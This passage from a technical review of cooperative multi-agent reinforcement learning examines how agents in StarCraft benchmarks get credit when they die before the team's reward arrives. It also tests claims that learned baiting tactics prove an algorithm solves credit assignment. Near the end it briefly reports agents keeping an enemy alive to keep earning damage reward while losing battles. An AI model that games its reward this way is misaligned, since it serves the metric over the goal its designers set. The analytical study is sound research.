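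The results on the two baiting maps are mixed. On corridor, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues at first found that only QMIX with prolonged exploration won any battles. Weighted QMIX improved greatly there after they changed the network that estimates its unrestricted value. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, QMIX came close to solving the map, and they concluded that the monotonicity constraint was not limiting it. By contrast, Hu, Cui and colleagues report that their unconstrained mixer beat QMIX on both maps over five runs. They also added a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and changed the training target, so the gain may come as much from exploration as from removing the constraint.

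## Credit for agents that die before the reward arrives

In the decoy game, the lurer's death and the team's reward fall in the same step. In a StarCraft battle they can be dozens of steps apart, and the bait is dead by the time the team wins. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) named this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as the problem of passing value back to a terminated agent from rewards that its remaining teammates earn. The agent must learn to maximise a reward without ever receiving it or observing the state in which it arrives.

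### What the bait's data leave out

Stretch the decoy game over forty steps. Agent 1 lures and dies at step 3, and agent 2 wins the battle at step 40, when the team gets its 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from step 3 is

$$10 \times 0.99^{37} \approx 6.9$$

If both agents fight, the team gets 4 points at step 40, which are worth about 2.8 at step 3.

Suppose the training code ends agent 1's episode when it dies, as it would in a single-agent game. Agent 1's data then stop before the win, so Lure is worth 0. Fight is worth 2.8 if the partner fights and 6.9 if the partner lures, so it is the better action either way. Although the reward is shared, ending the episode at death brings back the selfish incentive that agents had when the designer rewarded each one for its own damage. More exploration doesn't help, because the data from luring never include the 10 points, however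 often agent 1 tries it.

The same mistake can also teach agents to die early whether or not it helps the team. Suppose the team loses 0.1 points per step until the battle ends, a common way to encourage speed. An agent whose data stop at step 3 avoids 37 of these penalties, which total about 3 points after discounting, so it would learn to die early. SMAC's default reward has no per-step penalty, so this can't explain the baiting there, but it is worth ruling out in other tasks.

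### Keeping dead agents in the data

Most multi-agent methods avoid the cut-off by leaving the dead agent in the game as a dummy. Cohen and colleagues formalise this as an absorbing state. Each agent *i* has a special observation, $o_i^{abs}$, which it receives from its death until the whole team's episode ends. Two conditions hold there:

$$p(o_i^{abs}\mid o_i^{abs},u_i)=1 \;\text{ for every action } u_i, \qquad P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{u})=P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{u}^{-i})$$

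The first condition means no action gets the agent out of the absorbing state. The second means its actions no longer affect the other agents. In single-agent learning, an agent receives no reward after reaching a terminal state, but a dead teammate in an absorbing state still receives the team reward. The value of the win can therefore propagate back through the dummy steps to the moment of death, and the lure is worth 6.9 again. With the absorbing state added, the task is an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

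In SMAC, a dead unit's observation is all zeros, and according to Samvelyan and colleagues, it can only take a "no-op" action, which does nothing and which living units cannot choose. Because the dead unit has only one action, its policy learns nothing from the steps after its death, which only train the value estimates.

The designer sets the reward in an absorbing state, so the state doesn't create credit for sacrifice by itself. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), dead players also take only no-ops, and the episode runs until everyone has died. The designers expect agents to learn that they can't earn achievements after death. If a player is rewarded only for its own achievements, the steps after death give it no reward, and dying is as bad as it was under the cut-off.

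A second weakness of absorbing states is that the dead agent receives the same observation whatever happens next. Suppose half of agent 1's deaths are useful lures that lead to a win, and the other half are pointless and followed by a defeat. The absorbing state gets one value, somewhere between the two outcomes, so an update that looks only one step ahead credits both kinds of death equally. Cohen and colleagues point out that the spread of outcomes makes the critic's training targets noisy. They consider using a separate absorbing state for each outcome, but it may not be possible to know the outcome when the agent dies.

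### One value for the whole team

The problem is easier if training targets the team's value instead of each agent's. VDN trains the sum of the two agents' values at step 3 to match 0.99 times the team value at step 4. Suppose the survivor's value at step 4 has already reached 7.0 and the dead agent's is still 0. The target is then 6.9, and the error updates both agents' step-3 values. The lurer therefore gets credit for the later reward even though the network has learned nothing about the dead state.

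The lurer may not keep all of this credit. If the survivor can see the enemies leaving, its own value may come to predict the whole 6.9, and the error that reaches the lurer shrinks to zero, as it did for the gatherer who walked away. QMIX can also credit an agent for rewards that arrive after its death, with the mixer's weights scaling the errors. So can a central critic that estimates one state value for all agents, and LAN, whose agents share one value network. Cohen and colleagues note that several critics that handle varying numbers of teammates still learn a separate value for each agent, so they would still need absorbing states.

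### Masking the dead agent's critic input

MAPPO gives each agent's critic an input that combines the global state with features specific to that agent, such as its distances to other units. When the agent dies, its own features drop to zero while the rest of the input keeps changing. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, estimate that an agent is dead in only about 20% of the time steps in most SMAC maps, so the critic sees few of these odd inputs and predicts them badly. Their remedy, death masking, replaces the whole input with zeros plus the agent's identity number. They compared four versions on SMAC:

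| What the critic receives after an agent dies | Result |
|---|---|
| Zeros plus the agent's ID (death masking) | Strong on all maps |
| The usual global state | Clearly worse than masking |
| Nothing; the code drops these steps and adds the later rewards to the reward at death | Clearly worse than masking |
| Zeros without the ID | Worse on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where agents may take different roles |

Masking also lowered the critic's prediction error on the vast majority of maps.

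In all four versions, a dead agent still receives the team's later rewards, so this ablation tests how to present a dead agent to a critic, but not whether credit after death matters.

The third version is the most direct way to credit a bait. In the stretched decoy game, it would give agent 1 the full 6.9 at step 3 after a win and 0 after a defeat. Yu and colleagues call it theoretically correct and blame its poor results on variance. MAPPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends short-term forecasts from the critic with longer stretches of actual reward. Giving the agent everything at the moment of death makes it learn from the longest and noisiest stretch, so the blend no longer helps reduce variance.

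Masking has the opposite weakness. With MAPPO's discount of 0.99 and blending factor of 0.95, a reward that arrives 37 steps later enters the advantage directly with a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)³⁷, or about 0.10. The rest of the credit has to come through the critic's forecasts for the steps in between. The mask makes the critic's input the same whether the survivors are winning or losing, so a critic without memory must give the same forecast in both cases. As a result, a lure that wins the battle gets only about 1 point more credit than a pointless death, although the true difference is 6.9.

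Yu and colleagues used such a critic on corridor, where the networks had no memory. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z the critic was recurrent, so it could in principle retain information about the situation in which the agent died. The critic can assign credit for the bait's earlier moves more precisely, because it receives the full state until the bait dies and can detect that the enemies are following it.

MAPPO still reached a median win rate of 100% on corridor and 84% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and independent PPO reached 98% and 83%. A dead unit's own observation in SMAC already consists of zeros and an ID, so independent PPO gets the mask automatically. Winning on the two baiting maps therefore doesn't seem to require precise credit for the death itself, whatever strategy these teams used.

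Death masking is also used in robotics, sometimes in a form that denies dead agents credit for later rewards. Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026), in *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained two evaders to make two pursuers collide before the evaders reached a goal. They mask the inputs of inactive agents, add an ID and a flag for whether the agent is active, and cut off the critic's predictions for inactive agents. As described, that cut-off stops value from propagating back past an agent's death, so an evader lost early would learn little from its partner's later success. This may do no harm in their task, which asks both evaders to survive, but the same method would be a poor choice for learning to bait.

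### A critic that sees only the living

Cohen and colleagues instead remove dead agents from the critic. Their method, MA-POCA (Multi-Agent POsthumous Credit Assignment), keeps COMA's idea of a counterfactual baseline but changes the networks. One network encodes each living agent's observation. A self-attention layer then updates each encoding with a weighted mixture of the others and averages the results into a single vector, from which the critic estimates the team's value. The vector has a fixed size, so the same network works for different numbers of agents.

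At each step the training target is a blend of terms of the form

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(\text{what the agents alive at step } t+n \text{ observe})$$

In the stretched decoy game, the critic evaluates two agents at step 3 and only the survivor at step 4. The survivor's situation is worth about 7.0 at step 4, so the lure is worth 0.99 × 7.0 ≈ 6.9. The critic needs no dummy state, and it can distinguish a winning survivor from a losing one, which a masked critic without memory cannot do. But it loses any information that only the dead agent could see. For example, in a StarCraft battle it would lose track of enemies that had followed the bait out of the other agents' sight.

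A second network estimates a baseline for each agent *j* from *j*'s observation and the observations and actions of the other living agents, but not *j*'s own action. The agent's advantage is the target minus this baseline. Because the network learns the average over *j*'s actions directly, the method handles continuous actions, which COMA's original network does not.

Cohen and colleagues first tested the idea without any agents. They trained networks to compute the mean of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. A fully connected network received a placeholder of 0 for each missing number, in shuffled positions, to imitate absorbing states. An attention network received only the numbers that were present. Over 20 seeds, the fully connected network needed more data as the maximum number of placeholders grew, and the attention network learned much faster. Placeholders of −1 and 1 worked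 about as well as 0. A placeholder of 0.4 made the task impossible to solve exactly, because 0.4 could also be one of the real numbers.

This supports the claim that placeholders make a value function harder to learn, but the comparison favours attention because the task is to compute an average and the attention network ends by averaging its encodings. The comparison also doesn't test credit assignment, because it involves no rewards or actions.

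### Four games, one of which needs a sacrifice

The main experiments compared MA-POCA with PPO and with a version of COMA that represents dead or missing agents as zeros. All three used the same hyperparameters, with ten seeds per task. Cohen and colleagues report the results as learning curves, without final scores. PPO settled on a suboptimal policy in all four tasks.

| Task | What the team must do | Do agents appear or die? | MA-POCA compared with COMA |
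|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Push Block | Three agents push five blocks to a goal, some of which need two or three agents | No | Slightly faster |
| Simple Spread | Three agents cover three targets without colliding | No | Slightly faster |
| Baton Pass | An agent collects an orb and presses a button, which creates the next agent, up to 20 orbs | Yes | Much better, with less variance between seeds |
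| Dungeon Escape | Five agents get a key from a dragon and leave through a door | Yes | Much better, with less variance between seeds |

Dungeon Escape requires an agent to die for the group. The team gets a single reward of +1 if at least one agent leaves through a door that needs a key. A green dragon drops the key only if an agent runs into the dragon, and the collision removes both from the game. If the dragon reaches a portal first, the episode ends without a reward. Two pink dragons try to eat the nearest agent, so other agents also have to distract them from the one carrying the key, similar to baiting in StarCraft. The agents get no reward for killing the green dragon or picking up the key, so reward shaping cannot explain the sacrifice.

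The PPO agents learned to use the key when they saw one, but not to kill the dragon for it. They escaped about half the time, when one of them bumped into the dragon by accident, and their reward fell during training as they learned to avoid the dragon. This matches the calculation for the stretched decoy game. When PPO cuts an agent off at death, the agent gets 0 for running into the dragon, but it may share in the +1 if another agent does so.

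COMA with absorbing states eventually reached the optimal policy, but more slowly than MA-POCA. Agents can therefore learn to sacrifice themselves with the conventional method, and MA-POCA's lead over COMA reflects network design. Evidence about sacrifice has to come from the gap between PPO and the other two methods, which has more than one possible cause. PPO cut off each agent's rewards at death, but it also lacked a central critic, and it did badly even in the two tasks where no agent dies. Testing PPO with absorbing states would have separated these explanations, but Cohen and colleagues did not do so. Independent PPO, which keeps dead agents in its data, performs strongly on SMAC, which suggests that the cut-off at death caused much of PPO's poor performance.

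Sacrifice is also easy to discover in Dungeon Escape, because the dragon is visible and slow and a random collision is enough to reveal the key. It avoids the decoy game's coordination problem because the dragon is gone once one agent hits it, so a second volunteer doesn't ruin the plan as a second lurer would. The experiment shows that agents can learn to die for a delayed shared reward when their value estimates include rewards that arrive after death, but it doesn't show that the same methods would find a rare or fragile sacrifice.

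*Cooperation Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) reports that roles became fixed under the posthumous trainer, with the same agents moving and the same others waiting over many rounds. The paper proposes that agents take earlier rounds into account so that everyone gets a turn at the best reward. Taking turns matters only if each agent also has a reward of its own. Under a purely shared reward, there would be no unfairness to correct, and a fixed bait would be useful because it settles in advance which agent lures.

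### Teams that change during the episode

Researchers have recently focused mostly on agents leaving a team for any reason, under the name of open teams, and have said little about deaths that help the group. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, trained a Q-learning method and MAPPO on a small firefighting task with three agents. In the open versions, agents dropped out to recharge or repair equipment, new fires broke out, or equipment changed. Rewards fell in every open version, most when all the changes were combined, and training took about 1.2 times as long to converge. They attribute these results to misassigned credit and call padding and masking a workaround. But a team whose members leave to recharge can put out fewer fires even with perfect credit assignment, so lower rewards and noisier training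 losses don't show that misassigned credit is the cause.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "open" differently, for teams that are drawn at the start of each episode and include members whose policies the learner doesn't control. It derives each agent's value from the axioms behind the Shapley value. This addresses cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, but no agent leaves partway through an episode, so the question of crediting agents after they die doesn't arise.

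Thakur and Singhal do handle changes partway through an episode, but their method withholds credit for those changes because it assumes that the agents' actions don't cause them. A bait's departure results from its own action, so the method would tend to give no agent credit for the benefit of the death. Thakur and Singhal acknowledge this limitation and say that departures caused by an agent's own action need explicit causal modelling.

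Other researchers treat death as a fault to prevent. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, start from the observation that a team can't win if its members keep dying. They train a function B that adds up current and discounted future deaths, and penalise the team's policy whenever B fails to shrink fast enough from one step to the next:

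$$\mathcal{L}_B = \text{average of } \max\big(B(s') - (1-\lambda_B)\,B(s),\;0\big)$$

Here λ_B sets the required rate of decrease. When this penalty and the ordinary reward objective push the networks in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each update and weights the two equally. Hazra and colleagues report faster learning and better results than their baselines on StarCraft, which suggests that on many maps survival is a good proxy for winning. The penalty discourages baiting even when a team needs it, because it counts useful and wasted deaths alike.

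## Baiting strategies in StarCraft and the claims built on them

Hazra and colleagues train their agents to avoid deaths, whereas Avalos, Reymond and colleagues (2021), in *Local Advantage Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dec-POMDPs*, treat one kind of death as a success. Their method, LAN, won two of the hardest SMAC maps by sending one unit away to die, and they conclude that this proves experimentally that LAN mitigates the multi-agent credit assignment problem. Few papers draw this inference so explicitly, so it is a good one to check step by step.

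### What a LAN agent learns

Each LAN agent has a network that reads only its own history and outputs an advantage Aₐ for every action, a score for how good that action is compared with the alternatives. During training, a single central network also estimates V, the value of the whole team's situation, from the full state and all the agents' histories. The sum of the two serves as agent a's action value:

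$$\tilde{Q}_a(s,\boldsymbol{\tau},u_a) = V(s,\boldsymbol{\tau}) + A_a(\tau_a,u_a)$$

V is the same for every action, so it has no influence on which action the agent rates highest, and LAN discards it after training. Each agent's action value moves towards the target

$$y_a = r + \gamma\,\big[V^-(s',\boldsymbol{\tau}') + A_a^-(\tau'_a,u^*)\big], \qquad u^* = \arg\max_{u} A_a(\tau'_a,u)$$

where r is the team reward and the minus signs mark slightly older copies of the networks. Unlike QMIX, LAN does not build a team value out of the agents' values. Each agent tries to predict the entire team return by itself, as an independent Q-learner does, and V supplies the part of the prediction that depends on things the agent cannot observe.

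In the stretched decoy game, LAN's V receives the full state just after the lurer dies, including a healthy survivor and a distracted enemy. If the dead agent's own advantage is 0, the target for luring is about 6.9, as with MA-POCA. After a pointless death, both V and the target would be lower. MAPPO's masked critic cannot distinguish the two deaths without memory, and MA-POCA's critic lacks any information that only the dead agent could see. LAN's design is therefore sound for assigning credit after death.

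LAN does less to separate one agent's contribution from another's. In the one-step decoy game, with both agents acting at random and V at 6, a successful lure gives each agent's advantage a target of 10 − 6 = +4. Avalos and colleagues describe this update as similar to COMA's, but COMA would give the lurer +3 and the fighter +5, while LAN gives both agents the same signal, the return minus the state value. Because each advantage depends only on the agent's own history, it averages over the partner's choices and settles at +1 for Fight and −1 for Lure, so both agents fight.

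They also prove the more general result that LAN's action value, averaged over everything an agent cannot observe, equals the agent's ordinary local action value. Independent Q-learning is meant to estimate the same quantity. LAN may estimate it faster and from more current information, because V adjusts as the teammates change, but a perfectly trained LAN agent is still subject to relative overgeneralisation, as an independent learner is.

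### The StarCraft results

Avalos and colleagues compared LAN with independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on all 14 SMAC maps. They trained LAN for 2 million steps with at least 10 seeds per map and used one set of hyperparameters throughout. The table gives median win rates in per cent, and the last row averages the medians over all maps.

| Map | LAN | QPLEX | QMIX | VDN | Independent Q-learning |
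|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | about 90 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | about 40 | under 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z | 87 | 97 | 97 | 80 | – |
| Average of 14 maps | 77 | 67 | 60 | 52 | 30 |

The two baiting maps account for nearly all of LAN's 10-point average lead over QPLEX. LAN's scores of 90 and 40 on them add 9.3 points to its 14-map average, while QPLEX's scores on them add at most 0.7 points to its own. On the other twelve maps the two methods are about level overall.

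On the corridor map, one Zealot lures part of the Zerglings to a remote spot while its five teammates fight the rest. Once the bait is dead, some of its killers attack the main group, but most run through the narrow passage into the other half of the map. The surviving Zealots beat their attackers, wait for their shields to partly regenerate, and then go after the remaining Zerglings. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, a Stalker draws most of the enemy Zealots far from its teammates before it dies. Meanwhile, the others kill the enemy Stalkers and the few Zealots that stayed. They then easily finish off the returning Zealots, which no longer have long-range support.

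Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, a lightweight imitation of SMAC, tested the original's scripted opponent on three maps, including corridor. They found that the enemy units behaved exactly the same when the opponent's difficulty setting was changed and when the opponent was removed altogether, and they are reasonably certain that these units follow a single order from the map file, to march towards a fixed point and attack whatever they meet. This is probably why the Zerglings run off through the passage after killing the bait, since they have nobody else in view and resume their march. The tactic exploits this behaviour, and an opponent that kept track of the five Zealots left behind would have little reason to chase the sixth.

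LAN also learned to bait on 3s5z, where the armies are equal and baiting is unnecessary. Avalos and colleagues found that some trained teams fought in the open, as QMIX and QPLEX teams do, while others used the baiting tactic from 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They do not report how many runs learned each policy or which policy won more often, though they note that LAN was still improving when training stopped.

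This complicates the argument, because some training runs led to baiting and others did not, even though the algorithm, reward, map and credit mechanism were the same. The difference most likely came from chance events in early exploration. The open fight was also no worse a solution, since the methods that always used it won 97% of their battles, compared with 87% for LAN. Not baiting on this map is therefore not a failure of credit assignment.

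### From a dead Stalker to solved credit assignment

Avalos and colleagues' reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The bait acts at the start of the battle, while the rewards for killing the enemies and winning come later. The bait's behaviour is reinforced anyway.
2. This is easier in LAN because V is shared, so dead agents benefit directly from what their teammates earn.
3. QMIX and QPLEX introduce individual rewards through factorisation. In baiting, these individual rewards conflict with the team reward, so such methods struggle to learn it.
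4. Learning to bait therefore demonstrates that LAN mitigates the multi-agent credit assignment problem.

The delay between the bait's move and the win is a problem of temporal credit assignment, because a single program controlling all six Zealots would face it too. If LAN learns despite the delay, then V is passing value back through time correctly, but LAN may still not have identified which of the six agents earned the win. All six learn from targets built on the same V, so a victory raises the targets of the bait and the other five alike. Sunehag and colleagues plotted each agent's learned value over a game of Fetch to see whether it rose at the right moments. A similar plot of the bait's advantage for running instead of fighting would have been informative, but Avalos and colleagues show only win rates.

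The shared value, V, also passes later rewards on to dead agents, as claimed. But QMIX, which trains one value for the whole team, does the same, so this can't explain the difference between the two methods. The best evidence that V matters is the comparison with independent Q-learning, which Avalos and colleagues regard as LAN without V, and which never won on either baiting map. Independent learners that could see the whole map did no better, so extra information alone doesn't explain LAN's success. But V tracks teammates' changing policies, fills in what an agent cannot see, and credits agents after death. Avalos and colleagues say that two of the properties they claim for LAN, coping with changing teammates and assigning credit, cannot be tested independently.

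An experiment in the appendix of Avalos and colleagues' paper counts against the shared value as the explanation. In single-agent learning, networks that split an action value into V and an advantage usually subtract the mean from the advantages, so that they average to zero. The experiment did the same in LAN, keeping the same shared V and passing the same later rewards to dead agents. This variant beat ordinary LAN on 3s5z and 27m_vs_30m but failed to learn on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

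The decoy game suggests one possible reason. Suppose agent 1 lures 90% of the time and agent 2 fights 90% of the time. Agent 1's action values are then 9.0 for Lure and 4.6 for Fight, which average 6.8. Agent 2's are 1.0 for Lure and 9.4 for Fight, which average 5.2. If each agent's advantages must average to zero, V has to be 6.8 for agent 1 and 5.2 for agent 2, but the agents share a single V. Without the constraint, V can take any value, and each agent's advantages make up the difference. The constraint therefore fits badly when the same agent is usually the bait. This may or may not be what happened in StarCraft, but sharing a value with dead teammates is clearly not enough to produce baiting, and a network detail unrelated to death can prevent it.

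### Do factored methods discourage baiting?

The claim about QMIX and QPLEX is the weakest. Both methods train the team value on the shared reward and give agents no individual rewards. An agent that maximises its own value chooses its part of the joint action with the highest team value.

A better version of the objection is that QMIX's monotonic mixer cannot represent payoffs like the decoy game's and can lead agents to avoid the lure. But QPLEX does not have this limit, and Avalos and colleagues acknowledge that it can represent every decentralised policy that LAN can. QPLEX still won under 10% of games on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and almost none on corridor, so the limits of factorisation can't be the full explanation. LAN also avoids the lure in the decoy game with random partners.

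More directly, a factored method has learned to bait. *S2RL* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) added attention layers to the agents' networks in VDN, QMIX and QPLEX. The layers weight the units an agent can see by how much they matter to its decision, and an auxiliary training objective pushes the network to ignore irrelevant ones. The mixing networks were kept, and both training objectives use the team reward.

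Their visualisation of the QMIX version on corridor shows one Zealot leaving the team at the start and drawing away most of the Zerglings. Three others attack the small remaining group together, and a fourth attacks enemies that surround its teammates. The lone Zealot keeps moving to avoid being hit. Luo and colleagues call it "doomed to sacrifice", but they also say that it gives the others time to rescue it, so it is unclear whether it dies. Either way, the agents split up as LAN's did, and they learned this with a monotonic mixer.

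Luo and colleagues trained for 5 million steps on this map and reduced exploration more slowly than Avalos and colleagues did. Ordinary QMIX, without attention layers, can also win most battles on both baiting maps after tuning. LAN's lead over QMIX in 2021 therefore held under one particular training budget and set of hyperparameters.

### Checkers, without a comparison

As a second piece of evidence, Avalos and colleagues ran LAN on Checkers, the game of apples and lemons from the VDN experiments, in which one agent's scores are ten times the other's. Each agent observes its own position and a 3 × 3 window around it, and the game ends when the apples are gone or after 100 steps.

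LAN learned the right division of labour. The less sensitive agent ate the lemons that stood in the way, losing 1 point for each, and its partner ate all the apples. Three lemons in the top row blocked nothing, and the agents left them uneaten. Because Checkers was designed to test credit assignment, Avalos and colleagues conclude that LAN mitigates the credit assignment problem.

The paper reports this result only for LAN. Without results for independent Q-learning, VDN or QMIX on the same version of the game, a reader can't tell whether solving it requires a special credit mechanism. The paper also gives no score or number of runs, only a picture of the final board and a recording of the policy.

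Checkers also differs from baiting in the ways that matter most. No agent dies, so the game does not test credit for rewards that come after an agent's death. The lemon eater gives up 1 point, and its partner gains 10 nearby soon afterwards. The rules score the two agents differently, which gives them different roles from the start, so they never have to settle who makes the sacrifice. The experiment does show that a LAN agent can learn to accept a small immediate loss for a larger team gain, which is a necessary but fairly easy part of credit assignment.

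### The same tactic from an actor-critic method

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) reports the same tactic with a very different algorithm, MA-Trace. This is an actor-critic method in which many machines collect battles in parallel. By the time the learner uses a battle, the policy that played it is often slightly out of date, so MA-Trace reweights the data to correct the mismatch. Every agent learns from the same state-value signal, as in MAPPO, with no estimate of any individual agent's contribution. Over 10 runs, MA-Trace reached a median win rate of 91% on corridor and 87% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, though it trained for up to about 300 million steps, about 150 times as many as LAN.

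On the corridor map, its team splits in two. The stronger group hides in a corner and beats a few enemies there, while one or two units lure most of the Zerglings to the other side and die. The Zerglings then move to the far end of the map and wait, and the hidden group attacks them from behind. The waiting is consistent with what Michalski and colleagues found about the enemy's single order, since units guard their destination once they reach it.

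All agents in MA-Trace share one network, and an agent in the standard version doesn't receive its unit's identity as input. One unit can therefore end up running away as bait only because the units observe different things, such as their positions in the starting formation.

Zawalski and colleagues also tested different inputs to the critic. The standard critic receives the combined observations of all the agents, while another receives the full state, including enemies that no agent can see. The full-state critic has better information about what a dead bait achieved, so by Avalos and colleagues' reasoning it should make baiting easier to learn. On the corridor map, however, agents trained with it learned much more slowly and often failed. Giving the critic both inputs improved the results, but they were still slightly worse than with observations alone. Zawalski and colleagues could not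 fully explain this, but they suspect that some of what the agents observe is hard to compute from the state.

The MA-Trace paper attributes the method's strong overall results to its correction for outdated data. On corridor, however, a version without the correction learned faster and reached about the same final performance. Two of the three papers thus include an ablation suggesting that their main idea is unnecessary or insufficient on the map where the tactic appeared. Luo and colleagues attribute the same tactic to their attention layers, which let agents focus on the critical enemies. They tested those layers by ablation on other hard maps, and nothing in the corridor visualisation connects the layers to the decision to run.

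### When researchers look at other teams

Some teams win corridor without baiting. Michalski and colleagues trained nine algorithms on SMAClite with five seeds each and described the behavior of one selected model on each of six maps. For corridor they chose a model trained with MAA2C, an actor-critic method with a central critic. Its Zealots spread into a line that kept the Zerglings from surrounding them. This is close to the solution the designers intended, and *SMACv2* (2022), a successor benchmark, still describes corridor as requiring that solution.

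The wall may work better in SMAClite, which imitates StarCraft, than in the real game. SMAClite's Zerglings are worse at surrounding a line, and when the researchers moved the trained team to SMAC without retraining, its average return fell from 20.25 to 4.48. If walls are harder to hold in StarCraft itself, baiting has an advantage there because of how the enemy moves, and any algorithm that explores enough could learn to bait.

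On 2s_vs_1sc, two Stalkers fight a Spine Crawler, a stationary defensive structure. Michalski and colleagues call one of the QMIX team's Stalkers the "baiter". It draws the enemy's fire until its health is low, then backs out so that the Spine Crawler targets the other Stalker. This spreads the damage over both units and is meant to keep the first one alive. LAN's Stalker does nearly the opposite, though its behavior is also called baiting.

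Their notes also describe units that die for the team under independent learning. On bane_vs_bane, a team trained with an independent actor-critic method sent its Banelings, small units that attack by exploding, into the enemy while its Zerglings ran for safety and came back to deal with any survivors. This seemingly planned sacrifice is very easy to learn. A copy of the team saved at the very beginning of training already scored 18.97 in SMAC, where the maximum is roughly 20, and the final version scored 19.84.

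A unit that walks off and dies may also be a sign of bad training. *Two-Bridge*, a StarCraft II benchmark from 2026, describes policies that sent units in a fixed direction one at a time, each after the last had died, and lists these repeated sacrifices among the failures. LAN's Zealot differs in that its teammates use the time it gains them, which a viewer has to judge from the whole battle.

### Reading the credits directly

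If replays can't reveal how a team assigned credit, one could look at the credits themselves. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, replaced the neural networks of a factored method with small decision trees to make it easier to interpret. Their team value is a weighted sum of the agents' values, and the weights are positive and add up to 1:

$$Q_{tot} \approx \sum_i W_i\,Q_i, \qquad \sum_i W_i = 1$$

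Liu, Zhu and colleagues print the weights on still frames from battles. On 2s3z, which has five agents, an equal share would be 0.2. Early in one battle, two Zealots that are fighting have weights of 0.233 and 0.226. A third Zealot, separated from its teammates, has 0.163, which leaves about 0.19 each for the two Stalkers. When one of the fighting Zealots dies, its weight quickly drops to the lowest in the team. On MMM2, the healing unit has the highest weight early on. They conclude that the weights reflect contributions.

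The pattern looks sensible because the units that fight in these battles are the ones that contribute. That rule fails for baiting. A bait also leaves its teammates and deals little damage, so in a still frame it would look much like the separated Zealot. If its weight were also low, a reader applying the same rule would judge it useless while it was deciding the battle. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did not test corridor or 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so the weight their method would give a bait is unknown. They asked non-experts to judge whether the credits looked reasonable, but a person who equates contributing with fighting would approve the same mistake.

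### What the reports have in common

| Algorithm | Map | Reported behaviour | How the researchers identified it | Runs inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAN | corridor | One Zealot lures part of the enemy away and dies | Described from the trained team's play | Not stated |
| LAN | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | One Stalker draws off most enemy Zealots and dies | Described from the trained team's play | Not stated |
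| LAN | 3s5z | Either an open fight or the same baiting | Watched the learned policies | Not stated, nor the split between the two |
| MA-Trace | corridor | One or two units draw off most enemies and die; the rest hide, then attack from behind | Described, with three screenshots | Not stated |
| S2RL on QMIX | corridor | One Zealot leaves and draws off most enemies | Screenshots of a trained model | One model |
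| QMIX in SMAClite | 2s_vs_1sc | One Stalker takes the fire, then retreats | Researchers' reading of a selected model | One model |
| MAA2C in SMAClite | corridor | Zealots form a line; no bait | Researchers' reading of a selected model | One model |
| MIXRTs | 2s3z | A separated Zealot has a low credit weight, as does a dead one | Still frames with printed weights | One battle shown |

Three teams in the table split up in much the same way on the corridor map. LAN gives each agent its own advantage on top of a shared value, MA-Trace gives all agents an identical signal, and S2RL on QMIX passes the team's error through a monotonic mixer. Baiting would support a claim about LAN's credit mechanism only if teams with other mechanisms baited less often. These reports suggest that they don't, or at least that the mechanism isn't decisive. The three teams share the map, a scripted enemy that chases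 whatever it meets, and a reward with no penalty for losing a unit.

The evidence for the behaviour itself is also thin. A median win rate of 90% over ten seeds shows that LAN usually wins corridor, but not that it usually baits there. Michalski and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are only their own interpretations, and they selected models partly to showcase different algorithms.

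Zawalski and colleagues supported their interpretation of a replay with measurements. On 3s_vs_5z, MA-Trace's median win rate was 0%, and its agents seemed to be keeping the enemy alive to continue earning reward for damaging its regenerating shields. The training curves confirmed this, because the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports the same behavior in the SMAC designers' own agents. None of the reports of baiting include a comparable measurement.

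Researchers outside StarCraft have counted such behaviour. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) trained attackers and defenders against each other, defined four signature behaviours, and compared how often trained and random agents showed them, averaging over 100 runs. On corridor, one could count the battles in which a single unit draws most of the Zerglings out of its teammates' sight and dies, and the team goes on to win. Doing this for every seed of LAN, MA-Trace and QMIX would show whether any of them baits more than the others. *HLSMAC* (2025) instead builds StarCraft scenarios around named stratagems, including one about luring an enemy onto a roof and taking away the ladder. In one scenario the learners' army is too weak to win a direct fight, so a win at least shows that they did something else.

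## Reward shaping as a rival explanation

The LAN, MA-Trace and S2RL agents that split up on the corridor map all trained with a reward that has no penalty for losing a unit. That reward also gives credit for damage and kills throughout the battle, so it can reinforce a clumsy lure long before luring leads to a win. Such intermediate rewards, known as reward shaping, could explain much of the reported baiting even if no method ever attributed a victory to a unit's death.

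### What a win is worth on corridor

SMAC's default reward combines the hit points (health and shields) that the team removes from the enemy, 10 points for each kill, and 200 points for winning. According to Michalski and colleagues, SMAC divides each reward by the sum of all enemy hit points and all possible bonuses, then multiplies by 20, so a perfect battle is worth about 20. Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers to use this default on every map to keep comparisons fair.

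A Zergling has 35 hit points and no shields, so the most a team can earn on corridor, before scaling, is

$$24 \times 35 + 24 \times 10 + 200 = 840 + 240 + 200 = 1280$$

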